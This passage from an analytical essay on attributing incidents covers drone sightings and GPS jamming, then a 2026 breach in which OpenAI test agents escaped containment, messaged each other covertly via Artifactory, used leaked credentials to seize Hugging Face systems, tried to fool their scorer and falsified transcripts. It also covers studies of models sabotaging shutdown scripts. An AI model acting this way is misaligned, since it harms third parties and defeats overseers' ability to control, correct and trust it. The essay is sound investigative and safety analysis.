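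These reports are better evidence than a shaky phone video, because a thermal sensor detects warm motors but not reflections of visible light. But aircraft and birds are warm too, and the unclassified summary includes no images that outsiders could check. At another air station, soldiers spent about six hours trying to jam suspected drones and once fired a shotgun at one, but nobody found a wreck.

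Forsvarskommandoen (Defence Command Denmark) acknowledges weaknesses in its count of drone reports. The number of reports rose as it sent out more soldiers to watch the sky. It did not clearly know how much drone activity was normal over its bases, so it could not judge how far activity had increased. Until 29 September it filed every report as a "drone incident", even if nobody had validated the sighting. Two days before it changed that heading, it announced in *Regarding drones over Denmark* that it "can confirm that drones have been observed" at several sites.

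### Forty-three shots at Borris

One of the evaluation's four examples has since been discredited. On 28 September 2025, soldiers protecting Ukrainian trainees at the Borris training area fired 43 rifle shots at an object in the night sky. According to the evaluation, someone saw a flying object at about 20:05 and matched it on a flight-tracking service to an airliner at 2,800 metres. About ten minutes later, several witnesses saw something pass over the camp at 150 to 200 metres, and at about 20:20 the soldiers fired. The command found no relevant flights at that time and therefore thought it unlikely that the soldiers had shot at a crewed aircraft.

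TV 2 then found a text message that contradicted this timeline (sUAS News, *‘They just shot at a plane’*, 2026). On 1 October 2026 the army revised the time of the shots to between 20:06 and 20:08 (Lassen, *Forsvaret indrømmer*, 2026). A Norwegian airliner flew over during the same period. The army still believes the target was probably one or more drones, and the soldiers insist they did not shoot at a plane (B.T., *Forsvaret erkender fejl men afviser skud mod fly*, 2026).

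The correction removes the main reason to doubt that an airliner was mistaken for a drone, which was that no airliner had been there. It also leaves at most about three minutes between the first sighting and the shots, so the "airliner" and the "drone" may have been the same object. If airliners cross the area during ten minutes of every hour, a real drone would coincide with one about a sixth of the time. The new timing would then raise the odds of a mistake by a factor of up to six.

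The soldiers' estimate of the height is not good evidence for a drone, because nobody can judge the distance of an unfamiliar object against a dark sky. A 25-metre propeller airliner at 2,800 metres looks about as long as a 1.6-metre drone at 175 metres. Witnesses also said the object filled most or all of their rifle sights. A low-power sight typically shows a field about 6 degrees wide, or 18 metres across at 175 metres. Neither a small drone at that distance nor the airliner would have filled it, so part of the description must be wrong. According to Militarnyi's *Hybrid War Against Ourselves*, journalists at the broadcaster DR found that the airliner's lights and propeller noise matched the soldiers' description. The soldiers now seem more likely to have mistaken the airliner for a drone than to have seen one.

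### Sixty incidents in eleven countries

The Dutch newspaper Trouw made the most systematic public count, using a platform called Dronewatch. It reviewed about 60 incidents in 11 countries from August to November 2025. The Moscow Times' *Majority of Reported Drone Incidents in Europe Not Linked to Russia* (2025) gives the results:

- Four incidents, in Poland, Romania and Moldova, involved Russian drones that NATO aircraft had shot down or that investigators had identified from debris.
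- At least 14 had other explanations, such as ordinary aircraft and helicopters.
- In 40, there was no visual, radar or debris evidence to confirm that a drone had been present.

This test for a Russian drone is reliable but hard to pass at an airport, because it depends on debris. Air forces near Ukraine shoot at drones, so debris falls there. In Copenhagen, police decided not to shoot because of the passengers, planes and fuel depots below. A real drone that flew home would have ended up among the 40 unresolved cases. It would be wrong to assume either that none of the 40 were Russian drones or that they contain the same share of Russian drones as the 18 resolved cases.

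Other counts reflect public attention as well as drone activity. Paternoster and Schumann (2025) found in public reports that drone disruptions at European airports quadrupled between January 2024 and November 2025, with a jump in September. Euronews reports that Belgium alone had ten incidents in one week. Some of the increase may be real, but September was also when Russian drones entered Poland and Copenhagen's airport closed, which gave the public a reason to watch for drones and airports a reason to close sooner. A similar wave of sightings spread across the north-eastern United States in 2024, and the White House said that many of the sightings were probably of crewed aircraft, according to DroneDJ (2025).

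Public alarm therefore has much the same effect as loosening a radar filter. More people report whatever they see, including any real drones, but a smaller share of the reports are about drones. Officials can make this worse by withholding harmless explanations. According to DroneXL, Danish authorities had established by early October 2025 that several well-known sightings were ordinary aircraft, but declined to publicise it.

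Less public information is available about the other airports. Oslo closed on the same night as Copenhagen, and Munich closed overnight in early October after sightings that officials could not explain (Schrader, 2025, *Mysterious drones that officials can’t explain keep shutting down Europe’s airports*). No published investigation seems to have settled either case.

### Reasons to suspect Russia

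Danish officials had good reasons to consider whether Russia was responsible. On 9 September 2025, around two dozen drones had crossed into Poland. Romania reported a Russian drone a few days later, and Russian fighters entered Estonian airspace on the Friday before the Copenhagen closure, according to EBU Spotlight's *Drone sightings close Copenhagen and Oslo airports*. Prosecutors in Lithuania had linked Russian military intelligence to parcels that caught fire at courier depots in Germany and Britain in 2024. European leaders were due in Copenhagen for a summit within days. The incursions have continued. In September 2026, Italian fighters shot down a drone over Lithuania that the country's defence minister said was probably Russian.

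This record justifies a higher base rate for Russian operations, but it doesn't identify an object over Copenhagen. The drones in Poland flew in from the east, whereas a drone hovering over a Danish airport would have needed a pilot or a launch point nearby. The authorities investigated ships with Russian links but announced no connection.

Danish leaders hinted at Russia more than they accused it. Frederiksen "pointed the finger" at Moscow, in the words of Dawn (2025), but did not directly assign responsibility. Russia denied involvement. The chief of defence, Michael Hyldgaard, said in June 2026 that he had no proof but thought the answer could be deduced from everything taken together. That inference is only as reliable as the individual sightings, many of which came from anxious observers looking at lights in the dark.

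When the police closed the Copenhagen case, Justice Minister Nicolai Wammen said that adversaries in hybrid warfare do not reveal themselves. This is true, and it explains why a real operation might leave no evidence, but there would also be no evidence if there had been no drones. Rasmus Dahlberg, a researcher at Roskilde University, told DR that if there were no hostile drones, Denmark had in effect waged "a hybrid war against ourselves" by frightening its own population.

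### Von der Leyen's flight to Plovdiv

Claims about satellite navigation are easier to check than drone sightings, because most airliners and business jets broadcast their position and how reliable it is. On 31 August 2025, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen flew from Warsaw to Plovdiv, Bulgaria. The next day a Commission spokeswoman said, "We can confirm there was GPS jamming", and added that the Bulgarian authorities suspected Russia, according to Daily Sabah's *Russia accused of jamming aircraft with EU’s von der Leyen onboard* (2025). The Bulgarian government said the plane had lost the signal as it approached the airport. The head of the Commission's press service, who was on board, said the plane had circled for an hour and a half, according to BNR's *Von der Leyen’s plane circled Plovdiv for 90 minutes* (2025).

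The plane can't have circled for 90 minutes. Brussels Signal (2025) reports that the flight took 1 hour 57 minutes, only nine minutes more than scheduled. Ninety minutes of circling would have left 27 minutes to cover about 1,150 km, which would require more than twice the speed of sound.

The public data also count against a long loss of GPS. A plane's transponder broadcasts a number, the Navigation Integrity Category, that indicates how reliable its reported position is, and jamming normally lowers it. The tracking service Flightradar24 found good signal quality from take-off to landing, according to Euronews (2025). Spoofing, in which someone transmits false satellite signals, can leave the number high, but it would probably make the plane's reported path jump or drift. The data can't rule out a brief problem in a receiver that did not supply the transponder's position data.

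On 4 September the Bulgarian prime minister, Rosen Zhelyazkov, told parliament there was no evidence of prolonged interference. According to Public TV, he later said that ground instruments had detected nothing but that devices on the plane might have. The pilots had landed using a ground-based radio system, contrary to reports that they had used paper maps. Analysts Euronews consulted disagreed about whether there had been any jamming or spoofing.

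Jamming is common in the region. Flightradar24 describes pervasive interference around the Black Sea and the Baltic, and found some on the same plane's previous journey. SkAI, a Swiss data company, detected interference at higher altitudes in the region but no sign that von der Leyen's plane had lost its signal, according to Štandard. Such widespread jamming makes a short disturbance more believable but a deliberate attack on von der Leyen less so, because a jammer that covers a whole region affects every plane in it. The plane's navigation records could show whether a receiver lost the signal and for how long, but they would be much less useful for establishing whether anyone had targeted her.

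### What would settle a drone report

The Danish police did not confirm a drone at Copenhagen, but this is weak evidence that there was none, partly because they admit they lacked suitable equipment. The absence of proof is much stronger evidence when the 7,000 reports are taken together. Suppose a real drone had a 1% chance of leaving a wreck, a clear recording or an arrested pilot. If 700 of the reports had been about separate drones, the chance of finding no such proof would be 0.99⁷⁰⁰, or about 0.1%. With 50 real drones, it would be about 61%. The police findings are therefore compatible with a few dozen real drones but not with many hundreds, provided that the police examined the reports properly.

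Two people with ordinary phones could have settled some of these cases by filming the same light at the same moment from 100 metres apart. An object 175 metres away would appear in directions about 30 degrees apart, compared with only about 2 degrees for an airliner 2,800 metres away. Investigators could then compare the object's position with the broadcasts from known aircraft. A radar track of the object's speed and height would serve the same purpose, and a recording of the radio link between a drone and its pilot might show where the pilot was.

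Forsvarskommandoen plans a network of microphones, radio sensors and cameras. It will need to record what they pick up in quiet weeks, because better sensors will produce more detections whether or not Russia does anything.

A recovered drone is even better evidence. On 16 September 2026 police found one near the Danish defence minister's home and sent for a bomb-disposal robot. They soon identified it as a harmless hobby drone, according to Gândul's *O dronă suspect lângă casa ministrului Apărării din Danemarca*. But debris may not show who sent a drone. Thomas Ahrenkiel, the head of Denmark's defence intelligence service, has warned that Russia could stage attacks with Ukrainian-made drones. If one came down in Denmark, a launch point stored in its memory would be better evidence of who sent it than the maker's name.

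## The 2026 Hugging Face breach: an intrusion traced to AI agents

A nearly complete record of a computer intrusion may not show who was responsible, just as a recovered drone may not show who sent it. In July 2026 an intruder broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face soon had a log of more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions but did not know who was behind them. The intruder turned out to be several hundred AI agents that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was running to test how well they could hack.

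OpenAI had tried to seal the test off from the internet. The agents got out through a flaw in a program on OpenAI's network. They then found Hugging Face login credentials that users had exposed online and uploaded datasets that made Hugging Face's servers run the agents' commands. Between 11 and 13 July they took administrator control of some of Hugging Face's systems.

### An attacker without a name

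In its *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026), Hugging Face named no suspect but concluded that an autonomous AI agent system had run the whole campaign. It based this conclusion on many thousands of actions spread across a swarm of short-lived sandboxes (isolated computers), and on a control channel that moved itself between public websites. The tools looked like a security research framework. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

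All of this was correct, and Hugging Face was more careful than many of the officials in earlier cases. It was less accurate about the model, wondering whether the attacker had used "a jailbroken hosted model or an unrestricted open-weight one". (Users jailbreak a model by tricking it into ignoring its safety rules, and anyone can download and alter an open-weight model.) Either would mean that someone intended the attack. Hugging Face did not mention the actual cause, a developer's own test with some safeguards switched off.

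The disclosure also mentions separating real damage from "decoy activity", a term that implies a plan to mislead, but some of that activity may have been hundreds of agents trying the same things at once.

Hugging Face could not have identified who was behind the attack from its methods. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* points out that the operator used familiar techniques, although its speed and autonomy were new. A criminal gang or an intelligence service could have used the same techniques.

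### What OpenAI already knew

The *OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, which OpenAI published on 26 August, is the fullest account of events inside the company. The test was called ExploitGym, and in each of its 898 tasks an agent had to break into a program using a specified weakness. The agents could download software packages from an internal store called Artifactory. In May, agents in training runs began leaving notes there for one another, and some agents reached the internet. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed examples of both.

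On 27 June a monitoring tool detected agents scanning OpenAI's internal network. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using Artifactory to leave messages and to reach other machines. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. A week later the agents' traffic overloaded Artifactory, and investigators found that the agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI repaired the flaw and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. On 8 July agents invented a new way to leave messages and reached the internet again.

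Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company missed and failed to act on several warnings. That criticism is fair, but in June the responders correctly attributed the scanning to a test, which may have reassured them. In most of the earlier cases, finding that one's own side had caused an anomaly meant the danger was over, but here the agents were still running and looking for a way out.

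OpenAI says that on 5 and 6 July the leaders responsible for incident response either did not know about the message board or did not grasp its importance, although responders had identified it little more than a week earlier. Norway's notice of its 1995 rocket launch similarly failed to reach the Russian radar crews.

### How the two investigations met

| Date | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
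| 11–13 July | Detects the intrusion and cuts off access | Has not noticed the attack |
| 16 July | Discloses the breach, with the model and its operator unknown | Has not connected the breach with its tests |
| 17 July | Hears from OpenAI | Asks, as a customer, whether the breach affected its data |
| 19 July | Still has no suspect in public | Traces an internal alert to ExploitGym, but sees no link to the breach |
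| 20 July | Finds that OpenAI's evidence matches its own | Concludes that its agents were probably responsible |
| 21 July | Says it believes OpenAI had no malicious intent | Announces its role |

By 16 July, OpenAI had reason to suspect its own agents. Hugging Face had described a swarm of agents, built on security-research tools, that attacked over a weekend. OpenAI had been running tens of thousands of agents on a hacking test that same weekend, and some of its staff knew that agents had escaped before. If 20 organisations could have run such a swarm, and OpenAI was no more likely than the others to have done so, the probability that it was responsible was 5%. Searching its own network records for traffic to Hugging Face would have taken little effort. If overlooking its own involvement was 99 times as bad as a wasted search, the search was worth making at any probability above 1%. The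 delay mattered, because on 19 July agents took administrator control of a group of OpenAI's own machines.

That activity set off the alert that exposed the link. Investigators found that the agents had been storing files in an account on the platform of another company, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among those files and contacted Hugging Face to have them cancelled. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while responding to the breach. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, says his favourite detail of the story is that OpenAI learned it was the attacker while trying to help. Hugging Face added that its own investigation had also found the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same Organization 1 account.

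OpenAI says the two matching credentials were ones that Hugging Face knew the attacker had taken, which makes the match much better evidence than a match alone would have been. Another intruder could have found the credentials that users had exposed in public, and Hugging Face had also begun replacing credentials as a precaution. If, for example, Hugging Face had already replaced a tenth of all credentials in use and OpenAI had asked about 14, the chance of two or more matches by coincidence would be about 42%.

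The shared account was even stronger evidence. Its password had also leaked, so someone else could have used it, but a second intruder is very unlikely to have stored Hugging Face material there on the same days.

Records held by the two companies later confirmed the connection, because they agree on when the attack began and ended. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions from logs that the agents had left on an outside sandbox. According to Dubach, those logs show the first command with full control of the sandbox at 04:01 Universal Time on 9 July. OpenAI's transcripts, which record each agent's actions and reasoning, also show agents taking over an outside sandbox that morning. Hugging Face cut off access on 13 July, and agents still running at OpenAI noted that their keys had stopped working. The agents had some control over the machines that held both sets of records, but forging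 a match between the two sets would have been far harder than altering either one.

### Could Hugging Face have found OpenAI alone?

Hugging Face's evidence included the name of the Artifactory server, a clue that pointed to OpenAI. Its systems had also rejected some of the agents' requests as bot traffic because they came from an OpenAI server.

But a server's name does not reliably identify who is responsible, as the 1998 intrusions traced to Abu Dhabi showed. These agents broke into a sandbox rented by a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, and launched part of the attack from there. If Hugging Face had blamed whoever owned or rented each machine in its logs, it would have accused that customer, who was also a victim. OpenAI could have been a victim too, since a hacker inside its network would have left the same server name.

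Only OpenAI's internal records could settle the question, because they showed which tests were running and which agent had issued each command. Hugging Face could not see those records on its own, but it could have asked OpenAI for help. The two companies were already in contact on 17 July, three days before they compared evidence. If either had mentioned the server name or the Organization 1 account, they could have found the link then.

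This exchange also depended on goodwill. In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, Schneier (2026) says the breach would have caused an international crisis if the model had come from a Chinese company. He is probably right. A government caught spying might also claim that a test had escaped, so that explanation from a Chinese company would barely have changed the odds that the breach was deliberate. OpenAI's account is easier to believe because the company came forward before Hugging Face had publicly accused anyone and later let outsiders read the transcripts.

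### What were the agents after?

The first public explanation was that the agents broke in to steal the answers to their test. Fortune (2026) reported in late July that they may not have thought of this as cheating. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, told the magazine that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

Hugging Face could infer a motive only from what the agents did and took. In a passage Schneier quotes, the company says the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, apparently connected with ExploitGym and a similar test called CyberGym. A thief or a spy would probably have taken more, so this is good evidence that the test motivated the attack. It doesn't show whether the agents wanted the answers or something else about the test.

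The main evidence on that point is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' board. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. In their view, the agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer, the program that would grade them, rather than to steal answers.

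To pass a task, an agent had to submit a "flag", a piece of data that proves it has broken into the target. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would also check their transcripts and fail any agent that got the flag in the wrong way, so they wanted to learn how the scorer worked in order to fool it.

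Several findings support this explanation:

- The agents knew how to calculate their flags about two days before the main attack, so stealing flags would have gained them nothing.
- Of the tasks they discussed on the board, 93% came from a group of 198 that no model has ever solved, according to OpenAI. Many of those tasks are probably impossible, in which case there was no genuine solution to steal.
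- For most of the two days before the attack, the majority of activity on the board concerned ways to fool the grading, such as falsifying transcripts or swapping a target program for an easier one.
- Some agents left behind scripts that would report on the scorer after they had submitted their work. The scripts could not help the agents that left them and might have caused them to fail.

The last point is especially useful because it concerns what the agents did at some risk to their own results, not just what they wrote about their aims. Their written reasoning is also somewhat more credible than it might have been, because they seemed uninterested in falsifying it even though they worked hard to falsify the record of their actions.

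Wijk and colleagues described serious limits to their investigation. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report and allowed them to publish only 30 direct excerpts of the agents' reasoning. The three investigators had far too much text to read themselves, so they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that also powered about 5% of the attackers. These analysis agents made mistakes and tended to adopt the attackers' point of view, and the investigators could not rule out that these agents had lied. About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified entries, though those the investigators found were all small tests. The agents that had coordinated the attack had all stopped running by early on 12 July, for reasons the investigators did not know, so nobody saw what those agents would have done with their findings.

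OpenAI's report still says that the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online". That report drew partly on the outside investigation, so the two reports are not fully independent where they agree. Redwood published the same joint report as METR, so Redwood should not count as a third source.

Both motives were probably present. The search for Hugging Face credentials began when one agent wanted to see a dataset of another model's attempts at CyberGym, which could have helped with either aim. Many others seem to have joined because they were inclined to help their "peers". Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack started, more than 90% took part. There is fairly strong evidence that the agents as a group wanted to fool the scorer, but it doesn't establish what each of the 700 wanted. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents recognised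 the attack as unethical and outside their task, which contradicts Fortune's suggestion that they saw nothing wrong.

The agents were also wrong to think that the scorer checked transcripts. OpenAI's version did not, so they could have submitted the calculated flags and passed. Motive is a poor guide in a case like this one, because an analyst who asked who stood to gain from breaking into Hugging Face would not have thought of agents trying to get around a nonexistent check.

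### Why neither label fits

To Hugging Face, the breach was in practice a hostile act, although no human adversary had ordered it. The intruder had used Hugging Face users' credentials, taken private data and seized control of the company's machines, so staff were right to respond as they would to any other attacker.

"Malfunction" is no better, because the agents did not fail the way a chip or a valve fails. They found unknown flaws, divided up the work and adapted when OpenAI blocked their first route. OpenAI's containment did fail, and OpenAI also made bad decisions. It gave many agents the same Artifactory credentials, set impossible tasks and resumed testing after a repair that closed only one route. OpenAI also found that training had rewarded similar behaviour. One agent, told to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, broke into the place where the original was stored,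 copied it and received a reward. During one of the training runs for the main attacking model, agents probed systems outside their task more and more often.

The breach can be called an operator's mistake, but that leaves out the agents' part in choosing a target and breaking in. It is more useful to ask separately whether the event was real, what caused it and whether anyone intended it. The intrusion was real, and OpenAI's agents carried it out. Intent has to be judged separately for the company and its agents. When Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said "there was no malicious intent", he was speaking of OpenAI, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI described the agents' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks", without calling the agents hostile. Whether an AI model can intend something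 in the way a person does is harder to establish, and needs tests on the model itself.

The distinction affects what people should do next. Hugging Face had to shut the intruder out either way. The police would normally look for the person who ordered the intrusion, but no one had ordered this one. Preventing another such breach would require changing how OpenAI trains and contains its agents.

### Liability and telling the victim

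Schneier asks why the authorities have not charged OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. He compares the breach to the Morris worm of 1988, a student's experiment that spread across the early internet. The damage is comparable, but the legal cases are less alike. Robert Morris released his program on purpose, and the appeal court held that prosecutors had to prove he intended the unauthorised access, though not the harm. There is no public evidence that anyone at OpenAI intended its agents to enter Hugging Face. A negligence claim seems to fit better than a hacking charge, and it would depend heavily on what OpenAI's staff knew in June and early July.

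On 20 July, nine days after the agents entered its production systems, Hugging Face learned who had attacked it. OpenAI told Hugging Face the same day it made the connection, so almost all of the delay was the time OpenAI took to notice. OpenAI alerted JFrog, which makes Artifactory, much more quickly because the attack on Artifactory had disrupted OpenAI's own work. It reported the first flaw on 6 July, a day after it found that agents had taken control of Artifactory.

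Requiring developers to notify victims within a day of discovering an attack would therefore have made no difference to Hugging Face. If developers had to check their own tests whenever another company reported an attack by AI agents, Hugging Face might have been notified up to four days sooner, but the attack would already have been over.

Agents in OpenAI's training runs had used exposed Hugging Face credentials on 13 and 26 May, before the July breach. OpenAI has no evidence that the 26 May activity was connected with the breach. But if OpenAI had investigated at the time and warned Hugging Face, Hugging Face would have had six weeks to look for other exposed credentials before the agents used some to break in.

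## Telling intent, error and tampering apart in AI failures

The Hugging Face transcripts recorded what hundreds of agents did and wrote, but not what they would have done under other instructions. Developers can find that out by putting a model in the same situation a thousand times, changing one sentence and counting how often its behaviour changes.

### Five causes of an AI failure

Imagine that a company tells an AI agent to free up disk space, and the agent deletes the backups. At least five kinds of cause could explain this:

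- The agent made a random error. Models choose each word partly by chance, so they sometimes take a step they would normally avoid.
- It misread the instruction and thought that backups counted as waste.
- It exploited a badly specified reward. Its training scored it on the space it freed, so it learned to delete as much as possible.
- Someone tampered with it, either by hiding a command in a file it read or by planting examples in its training data.
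- It was pursuing an unwanted goal, such as destroying an older model that might replace it. A "goal" need mean no more than an outcome that the model's actions keep bringing about as circumstances change.

Each cause predicts something different when researchers repeat the task, reword it or change what the model stands to gain.

| Cause | Same task again | Clearer instructions | Different incentives |
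|---|---|---|---|
| Random error | Usually disappears | Little effect | Little effect |
| Misread instruction | Often recurs | Failure stops | Little effect |
| Badly specified reward | Recurs | May continue despite a ban | Fades if the shortcut stops paying |
| Tampering | Recurs while the planted text or trigger is there | Little effect | Little effect |
| Unwanted goal | Recurs when it serves the goal | Continues, perhaps by another route | Stops if the goal is not at stake |

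These predictions overlap. A habit that training rewarded may persist after the reward is gone and look like an unwanted goal. A model with a goal may also obey a clear ban because obedience influences its choices more than the goal does. Both problems arose when researchers tried to explain why some models interfered with their own shutdown.

### Why did models resist shutdown?

The dispute began with *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2025), a July report from Palisade Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour. The researchers gave each model simple maths problems and, partway through, showed it a notice that the computer would shut down. Some models altered or disabled the shutdown script and carried on. OpenAI's o3 did so in 79 of 100 runs.

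When the researchers then added the instruction "allow yourself to be shut down", three OpenAI models still sabotaged the script in some runs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro obeyed every time. Grok 3, Claude 4 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus had not resisted even without it.

Some readers objected that the models had received conflicting orders, because a model can't finish a task after it has shut down. Palisade therefore tried four clearer prompts. One told the model to allow the shutdown even if it had not completed the task. Another set this out as a formal condition, a third added "YOU MUST", and the last gave shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction". Resistance fell, but a model called codex-mini still prevented shutdown in 47% of runs when told to allow it even with the task unfinished.

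Models resisted more often when the instruction came from the developer instead of the user, although OpenAI trains its models to give developers priority. They also resisted more often when the prompt said that the computer held their only copy and that they would "never run again". The second result could reflect a survival drive or a model playing a part in a story. Schlatter and colleagues thought the models probably recognised the situation as fictional.

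Researchers at Google DeepMind built a similar test to find out how much of this came from ambiguity. In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, the third request for a problem produced a warning that the next request would shut the model down. A run counted as compliant only if the model made that next request immediately. Gemini 2.5 Pro went through 1,000 runs in each condition:

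| What the model was told | Compliant runs |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown in advance | 7% |
| A shutdown notice may come, and you must comply | 84% |
| Shutdown takes precedence over everything else, and this is how to comply | 100% |
| The same, and you will be wiped and replaced by a newer model | 100% |
| Shut down after submitting your answers | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in every run under the last three conditions, with about 500 runs each.

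The 7% figure overstates Gemini's defiance, because the strict rule also counted runs in which the model tried to save its answers or submit them early. In some runs under the 84% condition, the model did try to sabotage the shutdown, for example by renaming the shutdown script. The DeepMind team also noticed that the model sometimes did nothing because it treated this as the way to accept a shutdown. Their clearer prompt therefore changed both the priority of the shutdown and the explanation of how to comply, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

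Gemini's written reasoning supports the ambiguity explanation. Whenever the model failed to comply with the advance warning, it wrote that it needed to finish the task or save its progress. In 89% of those runs, it also wrote that the shutdown notice might be part of the real puzzle. One researcher compared this to an escape room, where a player told that taking a key will end the game may reasonably suspect a trick.

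The 100% figures are good evidence against a survival drive strong enough to override clear instructions, because such a drive would probably have caused at least one refusal to comply in 1,000 runs. But a drive too weak to override them would also produce 1,000 compliant runs, so the experiment provides almost no evidence about whether one exists. Google DeepMind acknowledges this, and claims only that the test is too sensitive to wording to measure such a preference.

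A reader of Palisade's report found further evidence against a survival drive. Suspecting that the models behaved as if a hidden grader were scoring them, as in training, the reader wrote a prompt that awarded points for finishing the problems but, after a shutdown notice, only for shutting down. Under this prompt, o3 avoided shutdown in none of 100 runs and codex-mini in one. Adding a warning that the model would never run again made almost no difference. The o3 result is the fairer test because the reader had refined the prompt on codex-mini and o4-mini.

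### Palisade's reply and the case of Grok 4

Palisade's researchers replied that they largely agree. They attribute the resistance to something like a drive to complete tasks and say they never claimed it came from a general wish to survive. In their July report, they did treat survival as only one hypothesis, but they also wrote that the "never run again" result suggested that models would sometimes show "survival-oriented behavior".

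Palisade objects that the instruction that worked for DeepMind did not eliminate shutdown resistance in every model Palisade tested. It also says that finding a prompt that removes a behaviour proves little, because some prompt among the vast number possible will always do so. The same argument applies to prompts that produce the behaviour, and Palisade accepts that readers may fairly ask how long it searched for one. It says it found shutdown resistance on about the second attempt.

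Palisade later tested 13 models. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reports that o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs when not instructed to allow it. An instruction to comply cut the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. A clarification lowered Grok 4's rate to 67%, and giving shutdown priority over every other instruction lowered it to 2%. Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* instead reports that stricter prompting raised Grok 4's resistance from 93% to 97%. The two accounts may describe different versions of the test, since Palisade varied the wording of the instruction and its place in the prompt.

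Thorstad, a philosopher, warns against drawing a broad conclusion from this. There was only one task, it involved no serious harm, most of the trouble came from one model, and DeepMind had eliminated resistance in the models it tested. The percentages are also weaker evidence than they seem against the explanation that the prompt was ambiguous, because a model that misreads a prompt will misread it in most of its runs.

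People still disagree about whether a model's drive to finish its task no matter what is itself the danger. In the discussion below DeepMind's post, one critic argued that staying switched on helps with almost any goal, so models will keep rediscovering it, and developers can't write a ban for every such step. A member of the DeepMind team replied that a model whose goals come from its instructions is much easier to control than one that carries its own goal from task to task. That seems right, provided the instructions still work in situations nobody tested. Conflicting instructions combined with a trained habit of finishing tasks explain the o3 and Gemini results well. The public accounts of Grok 4 conflict too much to tell whether the same explanation applies.

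### The consistent and the variable parts of error

If one run goes wrong, repeating it shows whether the failure is typical. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, turn this into a measurement. They ask a model the same question at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer lies from the correct one, and variance is how much individual answers scatter around that average. The share of the error that comes from variance is called error-incoherence:

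error-incoherence = variance / error

For example, two agents should each set a pump to 10 litres a minute. In four runs, agent A chooses 13, 13, 14 and 14. Its average is 13.5, so bias² is 3.5², or 12.25. The variance is 0.25, so the total error is 12.5 and the error-incoherence is 2%. Agent B chooses 6, 7, 13 and 14. Its average is 10, so it has no bias. Its total error is also 12.5, but all of it is variance, so its error-incoherence is 100%. Correcting the consistent overshoot would help agent A, while averaging several answers would help agent B.

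Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on science questions, coding tasks and questions about AI risk. For multiple-choice questions, they used a probability-based version of the formula. Error-incoherence rose as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions, partly because models reason longer about harder questions. But even on the same question, the longer half of the runs was much less consistent than the shorter half and about as accurate.

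Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. The remaining errors were more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, although the trend on hard questions was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small models to imitate a program that minimises a mathematical function. As these models grew, bias fell faster than variance, which suggests that they learned the goal before they could pursue it reliably over many steps.

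From this, Hägele and colleagues predict that advanced AI will sometimes cause something like industrial accidents but is less likely to pursue an unwanted goal consistently. The measurements support the first prediction better than the second. Error-incoherence is a ratio, so it can rise even when both kinds of error shrink. If bias² falls from 8 to 2 and variance falls from 8 to 4, for example, it rises from 50% to 67%. The ratio also doesn't show whether the remaining bias is dangerous.

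The tasks also had clear correct answers and, in the researchers' view, no badly specified reward. The researchers split bias into how far the model departs from its training objective and how far that objective departs from what its designers wanted. They write that the second part could dominate as models improve. Their experiments largely leave out this second part, which seems to have mattered in both the shutdown tests and the breach.

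Consistent behavior does not prove intent. A thermometer that always reads two degrees high is consistent, and so is a model that misreads the same sentence every time or obeys a command that someone planted in a file. Variation also does not rule out a goal. When Gemini resisted shutdown, it sometimes renamed the script and sometimes tried to remove the permission to run it. This behavior looks varied if a researcher compares the commands, but consistent if the researcher records only whether the model obstructed the shutdown.

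### Are researchers seeing too much intent?

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute think that many researchers infer intent in AI systems too readily. Their paper, *Lessons from a Chimp*, compares studies of AI "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of unwanted goals, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. The ape researchers lived with their animals and collected impressive anecdotes. For example, a chimpanzee named Washoe signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. Herbert Terrace then recorded every exchange with his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had unknowingly prompted many of the signs.

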